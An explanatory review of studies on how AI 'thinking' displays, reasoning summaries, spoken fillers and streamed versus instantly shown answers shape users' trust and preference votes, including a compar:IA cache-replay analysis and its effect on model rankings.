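Many chatbots display text about what they are doing while the user waits. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested how such text affects people who ask for help with personal problems. Each of the 234 participants described a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them, and GPT-4o gave a short suggestion for each.

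The researchers divided the participants into three groups. One saw thinking text that emphasised expertise, for example by promising evidence-based strategies, another saw thinking text that emphasised empathy and emotional support, and the third saw none. The researchers used a separate prompt to have GPT-4o write the thinking text, which was a sentence or two about the chatbot's values and intentions. Although this text resembled reasoning, it didn't help produce the chatbot's suggestion, because the prompt for the suggestion was the same in all three groups.

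| Rating | No thinking text | Expertise | Emotional support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 61.7 | 71.6 | 65.4 |
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 35.2 | 39.2 | 49.1 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.01 | 4.22 | 4.71 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.19 | 5.58 | 5.29 |

Expertise text raised the score for understanding and trust by about 10 points compared with no text. Supportive text raised it less, and that increase wasn't significant. Supportive text did make the chatbot seem warmer and more emotionally responsive than no text did. How competent the chatbot seemed didn't differ significantly between the groups.

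Only one of the four statements behind the trust score was about trust. The other three were about whether the chatbot had understood the person's goals, needs and intentions, so the score is only partly a measure of trust. The study also didn't measure whether people followed the suggestions.

The pause may also explain some of the difference, although waiting alone didn't affect trust in the CHI experiment. The thinking text stayed on screen for five seconds before the suggestion appeared, and Cox and colleagues don't describe an equivalent wait for the group without it. The researchers had tried GPT-5, a reasoning model, but found its real delays too long for a smooth conversation.

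Participants' comments show how the text could mislead. One person in the expertise group said the text confirmed that the chatbot was using sources it considered reliable. But the text only described an intention, and nothing in the set-up made this group's suggestions better sourced than the other groups'. The display could also backfire, as when another participant expected a strategic, personal response, received a basic one, and complained that "the effort displayed did not match the outcome".

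Tan and colleagues describe a study by Zhang and colleagues in which displaying the fixed message "Analyzing your request..." during a pause made a system seem more transparent and trustworthy. A message like this can appear before every answer, so people can learn almost nothing from it about any particular one.

### What thinking panels contain

Commercial thinking panels are more closely connected to the answer than the text in that experiment was, but they usually don't show the model's raw trace. According to Anthropic's guide, developers receive a summary of Claude's reasoning, and no display setting returns the original. A different model writes the summary, and the model that answers the question never sees it. For its newest models, Anthropic sends no summary unless the developer requests one.

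OpenAI's hosted models also hide their raw reasoning and provide summaries only on request. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason, while Anthropic cites preventing misuse. According to AWS's *Extended thinking*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but customers had to request special access to get it from Claude 4 models. Open-weight models can still show their full reasoning, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how companies that host GPT-OSS can pass its raw trace to users.

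These documents cover the interfaces developers use to build applications, so a chat app may display things differently. The table compares what a user might see.

| On the screen | Where it comes from | What it can indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | The model that answers | The text the model wrote before its answer |
| Summary | Usually another model | The main ideas of that text, if the summary is accurate |
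| Preamble | The model that answers | What the model wrote before reasoning further |
| "Thinking" or "Analyzing" | The interface | That the system is handling the request |
| "Thought for 9 seconds" | The interface | How much time passed |

OpenAI's documentation includes a sample summary of more than 70 words for the question "What is the capital of France?" The summary describes the answer as well known, then describes considering a hint of Paris's charm and deciding to be brief. The answer is "The capital of France is Paris." A user who saw this summary might think the model had weighed how to reply, but can't tell how much of that was in the raw trace and how much came from the way the summary was written.

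In user studies reported in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people found DeepSeek-R1's raw traces harder to understand than summaries of them, and more mentally demanding and frustrating to read. However, summaries aren't necessarily more complete because they are easier to follow.

A raw trace may leave out what decided the answer, and the summary shown in the panel can leave out more. For example, if a misleading hint appears in 70 of 100 raw traces and the summaries keep 80% of those mentions, the hint would appear in only 56 summaries. Summarising can also add or remove a "wait" or a hedge, so evidence about what these words mean in raw traces may not apply to the summaries.

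The length of a summary is also a poor guide to how much the model wrote. Anthropic warns developers that they are billed for the full reasoning, so the number of billed tokens won't match the text they can see. Anyone using trace length as a clue to difficulty would need the billed number, which a chat app may not show.

A model may have reasoned even when its reasoning panel is empty. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a reply describes missing summaries as expected in some circumstances, particularly when the model has access to tools. In 2026, another thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, reported a fault that left summaries empty for several GPT-5 models. Claude, however, sometimes does skip its reasoning when a request is simple. Developers can tell skipped reasoning from hidden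 reasoning in the data they receive, but app users may see the same blank space in both cases.

Readers learn even less from labels that give the elapsed time. In *Show o3 thinking*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that clicking "Thought for X seconds" opened no reasoning text when the model was o3. If such a label measures clock time, as its wording suggests, it may include searches and server delays as well as reasoning. The two people who waited nine seconds would see the same number on a timer that started when they sent the question, even though one wait was mostly reasoning and the other mostly queueing.

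### "Hmm" in a spoken reply

Delays are harder to ignore in speech, where people normally start replying within a second. Some voice agents therefore use fillers such as "hmm" to cover the delay.

In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) tested response delays with 54 people in virtual reality. Each person talked to nine characters, including a hotel receptionist and a museum volunteer, whose replies came from a small Llama model. The characters responded after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. During the wait, they either did nothing, showed a loading icon with a sound, or made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see..."

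The system needed about 1.5 seconds to produce a reply, so any further delay was artificial. The software picked each spoken filler at random from a list of six. A "hmm" therefore had no connection to how hard the question was or how sure the model was of its answer.

The spoken fillers made the 4- and 6.5-second waits seem shorter, but they didn't significantly improve how competent or engaging the characters seemed at any delay. The loading icon made no significant difference. When asked what they would like in future systems, 35 of the 54 people ranked the spoken fillers first.

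Unlike in the CHI experiment, longer waits made a worse impression. With no filler, people rated the characters as less competent after 6.5 seconds than after 1.5. Different expectations could explain the contrast. Someone typing a request for a slogan may accept a pause as thinking time, but in conversation the same pause can feel awkward or suggest that something has gone wrong. However, the studies also differed in their models, tasks and participants.

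OpenAI's current voice model can say "mhmm" to show that it is paying attention, and can keep talking while another model searches or reasons in the background, according to *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). At launch in July the background model was GPT-5.5, and since September the system has also been able to use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's release notes (2026). Uberti and Malkani explain that the voice model can fill only a short gap and can't hide a very slow response. Because the voice model produces the words in that gap, a hesitant "hmm" wouldn't necessarily mean that the background model was unsure.

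Maslych and colleagues note that fillers such as "um" help speakers manage turns and keep a conversation running smoothly, so they aren't purely signs of doubt. But people usually say "um" while still working out what to say, so the sound and the delay tend to have the same cause. In the virtual-reality experiment, however, a timer set the length of the delay and the filler was chosen at random. The listener could learn from "Hmm, let's see..." that a reply was coming, but not whether it was likely to be right.

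## The same answer streamed or shown at once

Delivery can also affect which of two answers people prefer. On the French website compar:IA, a cost-saving feature made some answers appear almost instantly, while others streamed piece by piece as the model wrote them. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, November 2026) used the site's records to test whether people judged the same words differently depending on how they appeared.

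The French Ministry of Culture runs compar:IA with the government's digital directorate. A visitor enters a prompt, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor can vote for one answer or call them equal. The site then reveals the models' names. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. They designed the site and expected that, if speed had any effect, faster models would get more votes, because a faster response might seem more fluent or reliable.

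### A random draw between new and stored answers

From 16 March 2026, the site kept a cache, or store, of recent answers to reduce its costs. When a visitor entered an opening prompt, the server went through these steps for each of the two models:

1. Draw a random number to decide whether to look for a stored answer.
2. If so, check whether the same model had recently answered the same prompt.
3. If there were stored answers, show one of them at random. Otherwise, ask the model for a new answer.

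Chen, Zhu and Zheng call a stored answer shown this way a replay. The developers wanted replays to look like streaming, so the software split longer ones into about fifteen pieces and paused for 0.2 seconds after each. But a bug cut the pause short whenever the answer beside it produced more text. The median replay took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for new answers to the same set of prompts.

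Chance decided whether a visitor saw a new answer or a replay from the same model to the same prompt, which separates the effect of how an answer is delivered from the effect of what it says. These effects are usually mixed, since long answers take longer to write and reasoning models are often both slow and good. About 93% of replays matched an earlier streamed answer word for word, and the rest probably came from conversations missing from the public data. Replays were on average only 1.3% longer than new answers from the same model to the same prompt.

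The public data don't show which new answers could have been replays, so the researchers inferred this from the site's rules. They found 11,699 answers for which the site should have had a stored alternative, and 65% of these were replays. The chance of a replay seems to have risen in early April, so they compared answers from the same week.

### Replays lost the vote

The main analysis used 1,005 decisive votes, meaning votes for one answer over the other. In 474 of them, voters chose between a replay and a new answer, and the replay won 22% of the time. After accounting for the prompt, the models and the week, replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points (95% interval roughly 17 to 34). An answer with an even chance of winning would drop from 50% to about 24% if it were replayed.

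The researchers also examined 265 texts that had received decisive votes in both forms. These texts won 57% of those votes when they streamed and 29% when the site replayed them. The draw didn't fully control this comparison, and a streamed text may have been more likely to win if its rival was a replay. When the researchers adjusted for that, the difference was 29.8 percentage points.

Voters could add tags to explain their choice. The table shows how a replay changed the results in both comparisons, in percentage points.

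| | Same prompt | Identical text |
|---|---|---|
| Won a decisive vote | −25.8 | −29.8 |
| Tagged "complete" | −21.0 | −23.2 |
| Tagged "superficial" | +12.7 | +12.2 |
| Tagged "incorrect" | +8.0 | +7.0 |

The tag figures compare a text with the answer beside it, so they also include any extra praise or criticism of that other answer. People could add tags when they voted, so some may have chosen a reason to fit a preference they already had. But if people use a tag such as "incorrect" more often for the same words when those words appear all at once, the tag is clearly not a reliable fact-check.

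A stored answer can become outdated if the prompt is about today's date or the news. This explains little of the penalty, which was still 24.7 points when the researchers excluded such prompts.

The effect is large among people who chose a winner, but most visitors didn't vote. Across all 11,699 answers, a replay lowered the share that won a decisive vote by 1.5 points, from 11.2%, and raised the share that lost one by 2.3 points, from 11.0%. If a tie counts as half a win, the penalty among answers that received any vote falls to 15.9 points.

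### Repeated prompts and short answers

The site could replay an answer only if someone had recently entered the same prompt, so the experiment covers an unusual set of questions. Many were short, such as a request for the capital of France. The most common prompt accounted for 19% of the 11,699 answers, and the ten most common accounted for 62%. The typical answer was about 60 characters long.

The votes were more varied. The prompt with the most votes accounted for only 6% of them, and the penalty was still 24.3 points without that prompt. In 545 of the 1,005 votes, the two answers averaged more than 1,500 characters. The estimated penalty was 19 points for answers under 300 characters, 34 for medium ones and 48 for the longest, but the first two estimates are very imprecise, and a separate test found no reliable trend with length. The results may not apply to people who ask original or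 demanding questions.

A replay may also have lost because people could see the other model still writing. Pairing two replays removes this contrast, but votes then can't show a penalty because it affects both answers. Visitors could also rate each answer separately with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. When both answers were new, each got a thumbs-up 5.6% of the time. The rate for replays was 3.0 percentage points lower beside a new answer and 1.4 points lower beside another replay. The contrast therefore increased the penalty but didn't account for all of it.

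### When a streamed answer takes longer

If people simply valued slowness, an answer that streamed for longer should also win more votes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng tested this with 324,029 earlier and later conversations in which both answers were new. They measured

slowness = ln(time taken ÷ usual time for that model and amount of text)

A slowness of 0 is normal, and 0.7 means the answer took about twice as long as usual. The kind of text being written might affect both its speed and its quality, so the researchers also estimated the effect of delays caused by congestion. They measured congestion by how slow the same model had been for other visitors that day, which shouldn't depend on what this visitor asked.

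Slower answers had no detectable advantage. The 95% interval for the effect of congestion doubling the time an answer took ran from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4, which rules out a large benefit but not a moderate penalty. This is compatible with the laboratory finding that answers seem more thoughtful after 9 seconds than after 2, because that experiment delayed only the first word.

Delays made people less likely to continue. About 23% of visitors asked a second question, and that rate fell by about 1.3 percentage points each time the wait doubled. When conversations were divided into tenths by waiting time, the rate barely varied across the eight fastest, whose median waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds. In the slowest tenth, where the median wait was 111 seconds, the rate was 3.6 points lower than in the fastest tenth. The estimate based on congestion alone was similar but less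 certain, and if congestion tends to last several days, the data are also compatible with no effect.

compar:IA's visitors know they are comparing models, so the researchers looked for the same pattern in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a free website that gave people access to ChatGPT. They analysed 4,378,514 replies from April 2023 to July 2025. People sent another message after 39.2% of them, and were less likely to do so after a slow one. The estimates imply that a wait of 13 seconds instead of 6 lowers the chance by about one percentage point.

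The WildChat result is clearest for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4 and newer models, congestion had no detectable effect on whether people continued the conversation. People may also stop because they have what they need, so fewer messages don't always mean a worse experience.

### Visible effort or easier reading

One explanation for the replay penalty is the labor illusion, people's tendency to value a service more when they can see the work being done. Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, asked 266 people to search for flights on a simulated travel website. Some got the results immediately. The others waited 10 to 60 seconds and saw a progress bar, either alone or with a changing list of the airlines and fare sites being searched. Everyone got the same flights. Among those who waited, people who saw the list rated the service 5.36 out of 7, while people who saw only the progress bar rated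 it 4.96.

In a second experiment, 118 people tried two sites with identical results, one instant and one slow, and chose between them. The table shows how many preferred the slow site.

| Wait on the slow site | List of sites searched | Progress bar only |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 62% | 42% |
| 60 seconds | 63% | 23% |

Most people preferred to wait if they could see the search, but not if they saw only a progress bar. Later experiments linked the benefit of showing the search to how much effort the site seemed to have made and how grateful people felt. The site's ratings did not differ significantly whether it searched 3 sources or 36.

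A streamed answer could have the same effect as the list of airlines. People may see the model writing and assume the answer took more work than one shown all at once. The effort heuristic would then lead them to prefer the streamed answer.

The other explanation is that streamed text is easier to read. A whole page appearing at once may encourage people to skim, while gradual text can hold their attention. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025), Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman showed people the same AI-written texts at different speeds. People rated quality highest at a medium speed, slightly faster than average reading, and also found it the most comfortable. The effect was small, and presentation explained about 2% of the variation in ratings after accounting for other factors. An effect this small is weaker support for a penalty as large as the one on compar:IA, but people there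 chose between two answers rather than rating one.

Both explanations predict that a replay will lose and that extra time won't help an answer that is already streaming, because the extra time shows no additional work and a pace slower than reading doesn't make the text easier to follow. The votes can't distinguish between the explanations because the replays changed apparent effort and ease of reading together. A larger penalty for long answers wouldn't distinguish between them either, because a long text that appears at once is harder to read and may also seem less likely to have just been written by a model.

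Chen, Zhu and Zheng propose an experiment to test whether readers prefer steadily streamed answers because of beliefs about the model's effort or because those answers are easier to read. Both versions of an answer would take equally long to finish, but one would appear steadily at a comfortable reading speed, while the other would hold back most of its text until the end. Researchers would explain to half of the participants that the timing is a display setting and has nothing to do with the model's work. If this information weakened the preference for the steady version without making it less comfortable to read, the preference would seem to come from beliefs about effort. If the preference survived, easier reading would be the better explanation. Asking readers whether a specific claim is correct, before asking which answer they prefer, would also show whether delivery changes what they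 believe or only the reasons they give.

### What this means for rankings

compar:IA turns its votes into a ranking with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a rating based on which others it beats. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, use a common scale on which

difference in rating = 400 × log₁₀(chance of winning ÷ chance of losing)

A model that wins half its votes against an opponent has the same rating as that opponent. Suppose replays made up a tenth of its answers and none of the opponent's. If each replay had a 24.2% chance of winning, the model would win 47.4% of votes overall:

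400 × log₁₀(0.474 ÷ 0.526) ≈ −18

In the June 2026 ranking on compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard*, the tenth-place model had a rating of 1114. If the site uses the same scale, losing 18 points would drop that model to around 21st.

The real distortion was probably smaller for most models. Replays made up only about 7% of first answers in the period, and they affected many models, so some of the losses would cancel out. But models whose answers the site replayed more often than their rivals' would have lost ground, even though their writing had not changed.

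compar:IA already adjusts its public ranking by default for the length and formatting of answers. In July 2026, this adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues found no clear evidence that adjusted rankings agree better with tests of ability, possibly because good formatting is partly a sign of a good answer. That objection doesn't apply to replays if the ranking is meant to judge the text, because the text is the same either way.

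Other comparison sites avoid the problem by waiting for both models to finish before showing either answer. *BigCodeArena* (2025) describes doing this for computer programs, and *Copilot Arena* (2025) for suggestions inside a code editor. Both answers then appear at the same time, but users must wait for the slower model, and *Copilot Arena* reports that programmers accepted fewer suggestions as the wait grew.

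In October 2026, compar:IA's developers changed the software so that each answer streams at its own pace. Replays should now take about three seconds, as originally intended. A 1,500-character answer would still appear much faster than anyone could read it, so the change may not remove the penalty.

A ranking meant to reflect the whole experience of using a model should account for both how answers are delivered and how long people wait for them. Votes are a poor measure of the effect of waiting, because when both answers are slow, neither gains an advantage, even if the visitor gives up and doesn't ask another question. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore recommend reporting how often people continue alongside how often they prefer each model.
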